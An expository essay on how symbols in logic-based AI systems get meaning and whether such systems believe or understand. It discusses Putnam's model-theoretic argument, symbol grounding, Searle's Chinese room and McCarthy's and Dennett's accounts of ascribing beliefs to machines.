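
| Symbol | In the warehouse | In arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| G17 | a certain box | the number 24 |
| Blue | things with some blue on them | numbers divisible by 12 |
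| Box | boxes | numbers divisible by 6 |
| Green | things with some green on them | numbers divisible by 3 |

Every number divisible by 12 is divisible by 6, every number divisible by 6 is divisible by 3, and 24 is divisible by 12. When the program derives Box(G17), we can read the result as "G17 is a box" or, taking *Box* as "divisible by 6" and G17 as 24, as "24 is divisible by 6". Because both readings fit, *Box* does not yet mean boxes by Hayes's test.

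Nilsson expected formulas to have unintended models. The remedy was to add formulas until any models that remained differed only in ways that did not matter for the machine's purposes. So the designer might record that G18 is green, that G18 is not a box and that G17 is heavier than G18:

Green(G18), ¬Box(G18), Heavier(G17, G18)

These are also true in arithmetic if G18 is 9 and *Heavier* means "greater than". The designer could add a formula for "there are exactly forty boxes". This rules out the original arithmetical model, because infinitely many numbers are divisible by 6, but it doesn't rule out a model that contains only the numbers from 1 to 240.

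### Putnam's argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a general reason why adding formulas can't exclude every unintended model. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* describes the easiest version, which rearranges the objects in the intended model. If a warehouse contains only a box, a ladder and a lamp, the rearranged model has the ladder wherever the intended model has the box, the lamp in place of the ladder, and the box in place of the lamp.

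| Symbol | Intended model | Rearranged model |
|---|---|---|
| G17 | the box | the ladder |
| Box | the box | the ladder |
| Green | the box and the lamp | the ladder and the box |

Box(G17) is still true, because G17 is now the ladder and *Box* now applies to the ladder. The formula that all boxes are green is also still true. The truth of a formula depends only on the pattern of which objects fall under which predicates, and the rearrangement preserves that pattern. So any formula that is true on the intended interpretation is also true on the rearranged one, however many formulas the designer adds. In the same way, the word "cat" could apply to cherries without making any true sentence false, if we reinterpreted all the other words to match.

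Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, starts from a puzzle about infinite collections. In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers (the numbers that correspond to points on a continuous line) than whole numbers, so no pairing of the two covers all the real numbers. A formal theory of sets can prove a formula that expresses this. But according to the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, any theory in first-order logic that has a model has one with no more objects than there are whole numbers. The formula can be true in so small a model because there it rules out only pairings that are themselves in the model. A pairing that covers all of the model's real numbers exists, but outside the model.

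Putnam extends this result from set theory to everything we believe. Even a formalisation of all science would have a small, unintended model. Adding observations doesn't rule out all such models, because at least one agrees with every measurement anybody will ever make. A natural reply is that we understand what we mean by "set", even if our formulas do not capture it. Putnam asks what this understanding could be, beyond the way we use our language, unless we have some mysterious power to grasp sets directly. His own solution was to give up the idea that truth is correspondence with an independent reality. On this view, understanding Cantor's theorem means knowing what counts as a proof of it.

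The argument also makes it hard to explain error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* explains that, by a theorem Gödel proved in 1930, every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic without identity has a model. If a formula could mean whatever would make the whole knowledge base true, no consistent knowledge base could contain a mistake. Even if the robot had stored Box(G17) when G17 was a ladder, some interpretation would make the formula true. Something besides the truth of the formulas must therefore constrain what they mean.

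Causation is an obvious candidate for what connects a symbol to its subject. On this view, the word "cat" is about cats because cats, not cherries, normally lead us to use it. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam replied that causality then becomes one more relation, as open to interpretation as the rest. Many philosophers think this misses the point. If causation fixes what "cat" refers to, it does so by connecting cats with our use of the word, not by appearing in a theory we hold. We could reinterpret the word "causes" without changing what causes what.

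David Lewis gave a different reply, which van Fraassen (1997) discusses in *Putnam's Paradox*. Lewis distinguished natural classes from arbitrary ones and held that an interpretation is better if its predicates stand for natural classes. *Box* should therefore stand for boxes, not for a collection of a ladder, two cherries and the moon. This rules out rearranged models but helps less with the arithmetical one, since the numbers divisible by 6 are not an arbitrary class. To prefer the interpretation about the warehouse, we also need some connection between the robot and the warehouse.

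Putnam's question applies to the designer's words as much as to the machine's symbols. Nilsson puts the intended interpretation in the designer's mind, but this doesn't explain how the designer's thoughts come to be about boxes. If some causal connection with boxes explains this, perhaps an engineer could give a machine the same connection.

### When a knowledge base has no model

Suppose another user of the warehouse system takes "blue" to mean blue all over, and therefore adds the formula that nothing blue is green:

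∀x (Blue(x) → ¬Green(x))

Together with the other formulas, this implies that G17 is both green and not green. No model now satisfies all the formulas, which rules out the intended model as well as the arithmetical one. Birnbaum objects that, on the model-based account, a single such bug leaves the whole knowledge base "as meaningless and incoherent as gibberish". Even formulas about forklifts and delivery dates would lose their content. People's beliefs often conflict, as Ruth's did about her spare key, without becoming gibberish.

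This objection is strong against the idea that models fix content without the designer's help. It is weaker if the designer's intention fixes what each symbol stands for, because *Blue* then has its meaning whether or not the formulas that contain it are true, and we can ask which of them is false.

At the workshop where Nilsson presented the logicist case, McCarthy proposed a repair. We add to every general formula the condition that the objects it concerns are not abnormal, then consider only the models with as few abnormal objects as possible. This makes the warehouse formulas consistent again:

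∀x ((Blue(x) ∧ ¬Abnormal(x)) → Box(x))

∀x ((Box(x) ∧ ¬Abnormal(x)) → Green(x))

∀x ((Blue(x) ∧ ¬Abnormal(x)) → ¬Green(x))

Blue(G17)

If G17 were normal, the contradiction would return, so G17 is abnormal in every model. But then none of the three general formulas applies to G17, so the program can no longer derive that it is a box, and the robot leaves it unpainted. Birnbaum objected that the proposal guarantees that a model exists, but not that it resembles what the designers of the original formulas had in mind. With a large knowledge base, it may be impossible to tell whether the model does.

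Birnbaum's other objection is to describing knowledge independently of its use. It rests partly on Cordell Green's discovery that QA3, an early theorem-proving program, could solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi only if its designer formulated the axioms in a suitable way. The program could succeed with one set of axioms and fail with a logically equivalent set, which has exactly the same models. A logicist can reply that the wording of the axioms affected how easily the program found the answer, not what they meant. Birnbaum thinks meaning itself depends on use, so that "prime number" means something different to him than to a number theorist, and its meaning for him would change if he studied the subject.

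### Meaning as role

Birnbaum instead favours a functional account, in which a symbol gets its meaning from the part it plays in a system's mental processes and, ultimately, in perception and action. That meaning depends on the inferences the system actually makes, not all those that logic would allow. In Nilsson's robot, for example, the role of *Box* is to lead from *Blue* to painting.

This account handles contradictions better, because a symbol can keep its role even if the store contains a conflict somewhere. It also passes McDermott's test, since renaming *Box* as G011 throughout doesn't change its role. But it makes meanings hard to share. Suppose the number theorist believes something about prime numbers that Birnbaum has never considered. If every inference contributes to meaning, they mean different things by "prime number", and it is hard to see how they could disagree about prime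 numbers or how one could tell the other something new about them. A defender can count only some inferences, such as the one from "prime" to "has no divisors except itself and 1", but then has to explain why those count and others don't.

The other difficulty is reference, or what a symbol stands for. Suppose a program has no sprayer or camera and only derives formulas from other formulas. In it, *Box* follows from *Blue* and implies *Green*. In the same way, divisibility by 6 follows from divisibility by 12 and implies divisibility by 3. We therefore can't tell from inferential role alone whether the program is about boxes or numbers.

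Connecting a sprayer rules out the interpretation on which the symbols refer to numbers, because numbers can't be painted, but it doesn't settle what they do refer to. Suppose Box(G30) gets into the store and this leads the robot to paint a ladder. The robot has made a mistake if *Box* means boxes, but not if it means things to be painted. Its behaviour is the same either way, so it doesn't show which meaning is right. We consider painting the ladder a mistake because we know what the designer wanted.

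### Running a procedure

Programmers often give a symbol a role by attaching a program to it. Nilsson calls one form of this "semantic attachment". Instead of deriving Heavier(G17, G18) from other formulas, the system could look up two stored weights and compare them. This can be much faster, because the system checks the formula in one model instead of proving that it holds in all of them.

But Birnbaum asked what gives the stored weights in Nilsson's proposal their meaning. Answering that the weights are part of the formulas' intended model would be circular, because we wanted to use the model to explain what the formulas mean.

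Woods and other researchers had made the broader claim, known as procedural semantics, that to know what a sentence means is to have a procedure for finding out whether it is true. Fodor attacked this idea in his 1978 essay "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother". Suppose we ask a computer whether Lucy brought dessert. It translates the question into instructions it can carry out, perhaps to check whether a certain string of symbols is stored at a certain address in memory. It can then print "yes" or "no". But the instructions are about strings and addresses, not Lucy or dessert. The translation replaces one set of symbols with another without connecting either to the world.

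A defender can answer that the procedure might use a camera to look for the dessert. Fodor regarded this as a return to verificationism, the view that the meaning of a sentence is the method of checking whether it is true. One problem with this view is that we have many ways of checking the same thing. We can find out whether there is a box in the warehouse by looking, by feeling in the dark or by asking the foreman. Learning a new way to detect boxes doesn't change what "box" means. Any of these checks can also go wrong, so being a box can't be the same as passing one of them.

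### A keyboard and a camera

A natural suggestion is that a symbol is about whatever it has the right connection with in the world. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) surveys several theories of this kind, which aim to explain in physical terms why a mental state has the content it has. He calls the subject psychosemantics, a term from Fodor. The theories could be applied, for example, to two databases that contain the formula Open(door1). In one, a caretaker saw that the door was open and typed the formula. In the other, a program classified a camera image as showing an open door and stored the formula.

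Informational theories, which Chalmers associates with the philosopher Fred Dretske, hold that a state represents whatever it carries information about, which is roughly whatever it reliably occurs with. A formula typed at the keyboard reliably occurs with the door's being open only if the caretaker is observant and honest and types carefully. It is a better guide to what the caretaker believed than to the state of the door. The camera doesn't depend on a caretaker, but the program would also store Open(door1) if somebody hung a life-size photograph of an open doorway in front of the lens. If the formula represents whatever it occurs with, it seems to mean "the door is open or there is a photograph of an open door", which is true even when the door is closed and the camera is pointed at the photograph. Chalmers holds that an adequate theory must leave room for misrepresentation.

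On Fodor's causal theory, a symbol represents what normally causes it, and an extra condition separates normal causes from misleading ones. A photograph of an open door makes the program store Open(door1) only because open doors do. If open doors stopped having this effect, photographs of them would stop having it too. But a better camera that could detect flat pictures would still respond to open doors. Because the photograph's effect depends on the door's effect and not the reverse, the formula means that the door is open, and storing it in response to the photograph is an error.

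The theory seems to give the same result for the keyboard. The caretaker sometimes types Open(door1) by mistake, but would not type it at all without the practice of typing it for open doors. But this practice exists only because the caretaker takes *Open* to mean open. If someone told the caretaker that it stood for "locked", the caretaker would start typing it for locked doors, although nothing in the database had changed. So the formula gets the right content through somebody's interpretation of it.

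Teleological theories, such as Ruth Millikan's, explain what a state represents by what the state is for. In Millikan's example, a beaver slaps its tail on the water to warn other beavers, which dive. The slap means danger even if most slaps are false alarms, because diving benefits the beavers only when there is danger. Natural selection has kept the signal because it was sometimes right. Suppose a heating system turns off a radiator whenever either database contains Open(door1). The response serves its purpose only if the door is open, so the formula represents the door as open, wherever the formula came from. Here the purpose comes from the engineers, but some versions of the theory allow that a program that learned to recognise open doors might get its purpose from its training.

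| Theory | Formula typed on a keyboard | Formula stored by a camera program |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | closely tied to what the caretaker believed, less closely to the door | tied to the door, but also to anything that looks the same to the camera |
| Fodor's causal theory | the door is open, through the caretaker's reading of *Open* | the door is open |
| Teleological | the door is open, if that is what the users of the formula need | the same, with a purpose that comes from engineers or from training |

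So the camera program does better than the keyboard on two of the theories and equally well on the third. But the human intermediary can't be the whole problem, because most of us learned everything we believe about Napoleon from other people's words, and our beliefs are still about him. The difference may be that someone who reads about Napoleon already knows what people and hats look like, whereas the database has no access to doors except through the caretaker.

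### A dictionary with no pictures

Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how the meaning of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself, instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He illustrates the problem with John Searle's thought experiment about a person who manipulates Chinese symbols without understanding them, and adds an example of his own. If you had to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese, you would look up one meaningless string of symbols and find only more of them, without ever reaching anything you understood.

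Someone who already has a language might just be able to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary. People who deciphered ancient scripts under similar conditions knew another language and a good deal about the world. Harnad thinks the task would be impossible if Chinese had to be your first language. Access to everything ever written in Chinese would make no difference. A purely symbolic system is in the same position as this first-language learner.

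If this is right, Nilsson's remedy of adding formulas has a limit that more work cannot overcome. Harnad describes programs that seem to understand a scene until a question reveals a gap, such as not "knowing" that a telephone still exists after the caller hangs up and leaves the room. The programmer then adds a formula to cover the case. In Harnad's view, the new formula only links symbols to other symbols, as a dictionary does, although a programmer who understands the symbols may not notice.

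Symbolists such as Fodor replied that a system's symbols get their meaning when we connect the system to the world in the right way. Harnad thinks this trivialises the problem, because picking out the things that symbols stand for is nearly the whole task of a mind, and attaching a camera to a finished inference engine would do little of it.

Harnad's alternative is a system built up from the senses, which he illustrates with a horse. When a horse stands in front of us, our eyes produce something like a copy of its shape. These copies, which Harnad calls iconic representations, are enough for discrimination, or judging whether two things look the same and how alike they are. Identifying something as a horse is harder, since horses look different from different angles and can look much like donkeys and mules. This requires categorical representations, which keep only the features that distinguish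 horses from things we might confuse with them. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn these features from examples and corrections.

The name "horse" can then attach to the category. Once the system has also learned to pick out stripes, it can define a new symbol:

zebra = horse & stripes

Someone who has learned to recognise horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra could identify one from the definition "a horse with stripes". "Zebra" inherits its grounding from the symbols that define it. Harnad argues that a basic stock of names grounded in perception, as "horse" and "stripes" are, would be enough to ground the rest of a language.

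In Harnad's scheme, neither an icon nor a category means anything on its own. A copy of a horse's shape, like a photograph in a camera, is about a horse only to someone who interprets it. Saying "horse" whenever a horse appears is just a reliable response. The name can mean "this is a horse" only if it combines with other names according to rules, as symbols do in logic. Harnad therefore keeps symbols, but they no longer form a separate level that could run by itself.

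A horse painted with stripes satisfies the definition of a zebra as a striped horse, but it isn't a zebra. A longer definition could exclude it, perhaps by requiring zebra parents, but a network couldn't easily learn to recognize parenthood by shape. It is harder still to see how "not", "every" or "seven" could get their meaning from sensory categories. A network that has learned to output "horse" in response to horses will also do so in response to some donkeys in fog, which raises the same worry as the photographed doorway. To count this as an error, we need some account of what the network was supposed to learn.

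To pass Harnad's strict test for grounding, a system must combine its symbols in the systematic way that logic requires and be able to discriminate, identify and describe everything they refer to. A program that printed fluent descriptions of horses but could not pick one out in a field would fail. Harnad accepted that even a machine that passed might lack subjective meaning, but thought no stronger test was available. The requirement applies only to models of the mind, so a useful automatic dictionary does not need grounded symbols.

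### Information and use together

More than thirty years later there was still no agreed theory of how symbols get their content. According to Chalmers, researchers had nothing close to a complete one in 2025, but most theories share two ideas. One is information, meaning what causes a state. The other is use, meaning what the state then causes in the system's processing and behaviour. Neither seems sufficient alone. Information works well for perception but badly for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, which no sensor detects. Use works better for abstract concepts but often leaves several possible contents open, as it did with the robot and the ladder. Theorists therefore increasingly combine the two, relying mainly on information for perception and on use for thought.

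A combined theory can answer some of the earlier puzzles. We could say that *Open* is about open doors because open doors cause the program to store it and because the radiator control that responds to it works properly when the door is open. *Addition* might get its meaning from the calculations that a system performs with it. Inferences already account for much of the meaning of the logical symbols. Part of what makes ∧ mean "and" is surely that the program derives P, and also Q, from P ∧ Q, and derives P ∧ Q from P and Q together, which a logic-based system can do without a camera or any other sensor.

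Researchers who study neural networks apply both ideas when they ask what a part of a network represents. They look for the inputs that activate it, and they change its activity to see how the network's output changes. We can test a knowledge base in the same way. The first test is whether Open(door1) appears and disappears as we open and close the door. The second is whether inserting the formula by hand makes the system do something that makes sense only if the door is open. If only a caretaker updates and reads a database, it will pass both tests while the caretaker is at work and fail both after the caretaker goes home. A system with a camera and a radiator control can pass both without a caretaker.

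These tests are easy to pass. Chalmers thinks even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70, although it may not have propositional attitudes in the ordinary sense. If so, a machine's state can be about something without being a belief.

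## Does a system that runs on such formulas believe or understand anything?

Suppose the box-painting robot's symbol *Box* is about boxes, thanks to its camera, its sprayer or its designer. That isn't enough to give the robot beliefs about boxes, since a photograph can also be about a box and has no beliefs. Searle argued that no program could supply whatever else belief requires. McCarthy thought we could properly ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat.

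### A clerk in a locked room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses programs that Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but a program with stored information about restaurants can answer "no". Searle argued against the claim that such a program literally understands the story, which he called "strong AI". He had no objection to "weak AI", which treats programs as tools for studying the mind. His argument therefore concerns whether a system itself has beliefs or understanding, and someone who accepts it can still use logic to state beliefs or to model how one leads to another.

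Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and passing other symbols back. They call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he returns answers, but he knows none of this. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's, though he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. But when the same people ask him about a story in English, he knows that the story is about a hamburger.

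A knowledge base can replace the Chinese writing in Searle's thought experiment. A clerk has six cards with the renamed formulas about Tweety, in which G1 is *tweety*, G2 is *Canary* and G7 is *Breathes*. The clerk also has a rule book for backward chaining that describes every mark by its shape. Someone slides a slip with G7(G1) on it under the door. The clerk works back through the cards to G2(G1), finds that card, and passes out the mark that the rule book prescribes. A bird keeper outside reads it as "yes, Tweety breathes". The clerk has never heard of Tweety and doesn't know what the cards are about.

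Applied to inference engines, Searle's argument runs as follows:

1. An inference engine responds only to the shapes of symbols.
2. The clerk can do everything the engine does by following rules about shapes.
3. Doing this does not give the clerk any understanding of what the symbols mean.
4. Whatever the engine does, it has nothing relevant to understanding that the clerk lacks.
5. So running an inference engine does not by itself give a system any understanding of what its symbols mean.

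The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives a more general version of the argument, which Searle published in 1984. His premises are that programs are purely syntactic (they work on the form of symbols), that human minds have semantics (their states have content), and that syntax is not enough for semantics. He concludes that no program is enough for a mind. He uses the room to support the third premise.

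The clerk may understand some of the symbols. After a day of applying the rules for the arrow, a clever clerk might realise that it works like "if ... then", because the rules for using a logical symbol are a large part of its meaning. But practice with the cards would never reveal that G2 stands for canaries.

Searle also objects that a belief has no particular form. People can express the belief that it is raining in many languages, so its content and direction of fit make it that belief. This objection does not refute Fodor's view, because an inner sentence with a different form could have the same meaning and play the same role.

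### Borrowed meaning

When the bird keeper reads the clerk's answer as being about Tweety, the keeper supplies the meaning. Searle thinks this is true of every computer. In his view, a computer's apparent intentionality is derived, because it lies only in the minds of the people who program and use the computer. Only genuine mental states, such as the keeper's own beliefs about Tweety, have original intentionality. He similarly explains why we say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. Our tools serve our purposes, so we naturally describe them as if they had purposes themselves.

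But interpretation doesn't always settle what something is about. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a photo of Alan Turing is still a photo of Turing when a viewer takes it for somebody else. Likewise, if a robot's location causes it to produce the sentence "I am now in the clock-room", the sentence is about that robot even if a listener thinks it is about another. The viewer and the listener couldn't be mistaken if their interpretations fixed the content. If causes can fix content in this way, a machine's states could have some intentionality of their own.

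Daniel Dennett rejects the distinction by holding that all intentionality is derived, including our own, because we ascribe contents to people, animals and ourselves to predict behavior. If he is right, having derived content does not set a knowledge base apart from us. But interpreting something is itself a state with content. If every interpreter's thoughts got their content from a further interpretation, it would be hard to see how any interpreting could begin.

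### The clerk and the whole system

Many critics dispute step 4. According to the systems reply, the person in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, and the system as a whole understands Chinese.

This reply seems especially natural for a knowledge base, because the clerk corresponds only to the inference engine. People who build such systems don't attribute the beliefs to the engine. If we replace the cards about birds with cards about telephones, the same clerk will answer questions about telephones.

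Searle answers the objection that the whole system understands Chinese by having the person memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in their head. The whole system is then inside the person, who still understands no Chinese. Some opponents replied that the person's head now contains two subsystems, one of which understands Chinese. Searle says the two are nothing alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He adds that if having inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, we would have to say that the stomach understands, since we can describe it as processing information too.

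McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, compares Searle's Chinese room to Stevenson's story of Jekyll and Hyde. Mr Hyde carries out in his head a process called Dr Jekyll, which conducts a conversation in Chinese. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy contends that Jekyll does, provided that certain other conditions for understanding are met. The philosopher David Cole supports a similar view by imagining questions in Chinese such as "How tall are you?" and "What is your attitude toward Mao?" The answers would not describe Searle's height or opinions, so if they belong to anyone, it is someone else.

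Searle's memorising step does not refute the systems reply. He assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, no process in the person does. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although most of us could not solve them. But the systems reply doesn't establish that the system understands, because its only evidence is the quality of the answers. Cole's examples are persuasive because they involve a conversation as wide-ranging as a real person's, whereas six formulas about a canary provide very little that could be credited with a mind.

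### A robot around the room

Defenders of the robot reply concede that a program shut in a room understands nothing, and propose putting the computer in a robot that can see and move. Searle sees this as an admission that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols, and he thinks that adding the robot doesn't produce understanding either. If the clerk were inside Nilsson's robot, the camera could deliver a card with the renamed form of Blue(G17) on it. The clerk would derive the renamed form of Box(G17) and post it through a slot, which would set off the sprayer. The clerk would have painted a box without knowing that there was a box, a sprayer or any paint.

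Fodor agreed with Searle that running the right program is not enough for having beliefs, but he thought a computer could have them if it had the right causal connections to the world. He thought a connection that passes through a person inside the robot is the wrong kind, and its failure does not show that every kind fails. Fodor later argued that the person in the room does not run the program at all, because in a real machine one symbol must cause the next directly, with nobody in between. Searle replied that this was perhaps the most desperate of all the criticisms of his argument.

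Fodor's first point is the better one. The clerk example shows that we could put an uncomprehending person between the camera and the sprayer, but we learn little from this about a robot with nobody in it. Still, defenders of this reply concede that formulas and an inference engine are not enough for belief, because the robot's beliefs, if it has any, depend partly on its camera and sprayer. The possession claim therefore has to count the system's connections to the world as part of using formulas "in the right way".

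### Water pipes and neurons

In the brain simulator reply, a program reproduces every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker answering questions about a story. According to the reply, we can't deny that the program understands without also denying that the speaker does. Searle replaces the computer with a set of water pipes, one for each connection between neurons, and a man who opens and closes the valves according to a rule book. He argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and concludes that the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause understanding.

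In the original room, Searle could report that he understood nothing, but the pipes can't report anything, so we have to rely on our sense that plumbing doesn't think, which may be a poor guide. Zenon Pylyshyn imagines surgeons replacing your brain cells one at a time with circuits that do exactly the same job. You would go on speaking just as you do now. If Searle is right, you would at some point stop meaning anything by your words, and it is hard to say when.

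Even if the reply succeeds, it gives little support to logicism. A program that simulates neurons contains information about neurons, but no formula that means the door is open. Paul and Patricia Churchland accept that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, because they think it works in the wrong way. In their view, the brain is a network that transforms patterns of activity rather than following rules for manipulating symbols. One can therefore agree with Searle about systems like Nilsson's but reject his conclusion about computers in general.

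Searle adds that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, so we shouldn't expect a simulation of understanding to understand. This comparison works less well for inference, because a program that simulates deriving Q from P and P → Q really does derive Q. The argument depends on whether understanding is more like rain or inference, which the comparison doesn't establish.

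### Can enough syntax amount to meaning?

Some critics deny that a running program is purely syntactic. David Chalmers parodies the argument that syntax is not enough for meaning: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. This reasoning ignores what happens when somebody follows the recipe. Similarly, the printed code of an inference engine does nothing, but a running engine is a physical system in which a stored formula can set off a sprayer. This shows that a program's effects can go beyond syntax, but not that they include meaning.

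Searle later made a more radical claim, that whether something is running a program depends on how an observer describes it. Akman (2003), in *Reading McDermott*, quotes his example of a wall that is running the word processor Wordstar because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the program's structure. If this were right, every wall would also be running an inference engine. But a program determines what would happen in other circumstances as well as what does happen. Nilsson's robot would behave differently if we gave it another formula, but we can't give a wall a formula and have it derive the consequences.

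William Rapaport, who helped to develop SNePS, answers Searle by arguing for "syntactic semantics". On this view, understanding a word means linking it to concepts, which a system can represent as further symbols. For example, a system might link a node for "kiwi" to nodes for "bird" and "flightless", and perhaps to stored images of kiwis. It would understand the word if it had enough of the right links. Rapaport has compared the person in the room with Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child and learned language through touch.

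Searle would answer that this gives the computer only more symbols. Rapaport can ask what more a person has, since we don't have kiwis in our heads either, only states that represent them and other states linked to those. Linking words to other words does not seem to be enough, because the same pattern of links can fit another subject, just as the formulas fit both boxes and multiples of six. Linking words to images from a camera looks more promising, but then the meaning depends partly on where the images came from, which is not a matter of syntax. So Rapaport's proposal plausibly describes what understanding is like from the inside, but it explains less well what makes it understanding of kiwis.

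Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report on the 2020 PhilPapers survey of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. Asked whether the Chinese room understands, 67 per cent said it doesn't and 18 per cent said it does. The question was about the room, not the person in it, so most of these philosophers seem to reject the systems reply for the original case. We can't tell from these answers how many would say the same of a robot or a simulated brain.

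### What a thermostat believes

McCarthy (1979) argues in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it, and it can be legitimate without being very useful.

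Even someone with a complete listing of a program may need to ascribe beliefs to it, because we usually can't observe its state directly and simulating it might be a billion times too slow. Suppose a computer shared by many users won't run one person's program. Perhaps it believes that the user doesn't want to run anything, that the user's quota is exhausted, or that the program needs something unavailable. An engineer can often test these hypotheses while knowing little about how the system works inside.

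The upstairs of McCarthy's house once became too hot because the system tried to shut off the hot water and couldn't, as a valve was stuck. Two other possible explanations, both wrong, were that the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or that the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold.

A single thermostat is the simplest case. It needs three beliefs and one goal, that the room should be OK:

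| Room temperature | What the thermostat does | Belief that McCarthy ascribes |
|---|---|---|
| a degree or more above the setting | turns off the heat | The room is too hot. |
| a degree or more below the setting | turns on the heat | The room is too cold. |
| in between | leaves the heat as it is | The room is OK. |

The thermostat has no opinion on whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and it doesn't believe that it believes anything. McCarthy also denies that it understands the concept of being too cold. The parts of the sentence "The room is too cold" belong to our language, not to the thermostat.

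### A definition one level up

The table amounts to a predicate B(s, p), which is true when the thermostat in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. Another machine would need a different predicate. McCarthy could not see how to write one that would work for every machine, and thought it was impossible. He proposed a "second-order structural definition" instead:

β(W, M, B)

This means that B is a good way of ascribing beliefs to machine M in world W. The definition is second-order because it applies to a predicate, whereas B applies to states and sentences. "Good" means that the beliefs agree with our ideas about what the machine would believe, not that they are true. McCarthy's criteria are roughly these:

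- The beliefs include sufficiently obvious consequences of some of the others.
- They change in a reasonable way, through inference, observation or communication, and not too quickly.
- They are as consistent as possible.
- Together with the machine's goals, they make its behaviour somewhat rational.
- They include what the machine asserts, unless we are ascribing to it a goal that involves lying.
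- Where appropriate, they include beliefs about itself, such as that it does not know how to fly to Boston.
- They are no more numerous than we need to account for its behaviour and its changes of state.

The last criterion stops us from ascribing beliefs to stones. If several predicates meet the criteria reasonably well, the machine believes only what all of them ascribe to it. McCarthy compares this to breaking a code, where we can't prove that our solution is the only one but almost never find a second unless the message is very short.

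None of this requires the machine to contain sentences. If a program does store sentences and reason from them, McCarthy hoped the definition would support ascribing those sentences to it as beliefs, and thought it would be embarrassing if an entirely different set did as well or better. To test the criteria, suppose Nilsson's robot has stored Blue(G17) and the formula that blue things are boxes, but has not yet derived Box(G17). The first criterion favours saying that the robot believes G17 is a box, because this is an obvious consequence of what it has stored. The fourth favours saying that it does not, because a robot that wants boxes to be green and believes that G17 is a box should be painting it. McCarthy expected the criteria to remain rather vague, and here they seem vague in the same way as our ordinary talk about what people believe.

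Searle argued that this approach undermined the study of the mind, which starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't. A theory that denies such facts, he said, is false. Real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational. If a piece of metal on the wall has beliefs in the same sense as our children do, then minds are everywhere, and a science of the mind cannot explain how minds differ from livers.

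McCarthy replied that he ascribed beliefs only to systems that we can describe best by doing so, not to all machinery. If we tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, the child will know what to expect. He argued that thermostats belong in a theory of belief for the same reason that 0 and 1 belong in the number system, although nobody would need numbers if every collection had at most one member.

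The comparison with numbers is a good defence of including simple cases in a theory, but McCarthy's own test for legitimacy counts against the thermostat. If we hear that a woman believes the room is too cold, we learn that she may shiver, shut the window, or be surprised to see the thermometer at 25 degrees, whereas if we hear it of a thermostat, we learn only that it will turn on the heat. The two ascriptions overlap but do not express the same information. A system with many formulas and many uses for each comes closer to passing the test.

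### The intentional stance

Dennett's view resembles McCarthy's and also Newell's knowledge level. We can predict what a thing will do from its physics or its design. We can also treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett calls this last method the intentional stance. For him, any system whose behaviour it predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

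This doesn't make thermostats believers, because Dennett counts a system as a believer only if the intentional stance explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. We can predict a thermostat well from its design, and we can predict Nilsson's robot the same way while it has only two formulas. If it had two million, nobody could follow the program step by step, and it would be much easier to ask what the robot has learned and what it is trying to do. So whether the robot is a believer may depend on how complicated it is, which seems strange if we expect belief to depend on what kind of state is inside it.

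McCarthy thought that Dennett was too generous to chess programs. He wrote in 1979 that their beliefs almost always concern particular positions and that they believe almost no general propositions about chess. This fits the program that "thinks it should get its queen out early", which could not use that general belief for anything else, such as explaining an opponent's mistake.

### What theories of belief imply

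Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply the leading theories of belief to "language agents", programs that keep a file of English sentences about what they have observed and what they want, and use a language model to plan from it. They argue that on almost all the theories such agents can have beliefs and desires. A logic-based system also keeps a file of sentences, so the same theories apply to it, but they give less support for attributing beliefs and desires to it.

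| Theory | What it takes to believe that the door is open | What follows for a logic-based system |
|---|---|---|
| Representational (Fodor) | a stored item that means that the door is open and plays the part of a belief | It can have beliefs if its formulas have content and it also has something like desires. |
| Narrow dispositional (Robert Stalnaker, Ruth Marcus) | dispositions to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the door were open | The answer depends on what it would do, and it does not need formulas. |
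| Wide dispositional (Eric Schwitzgebel) | dispositions to act, to reason and to have certain conscious experiences | It is at best a borderline believer unless it is conscious. |
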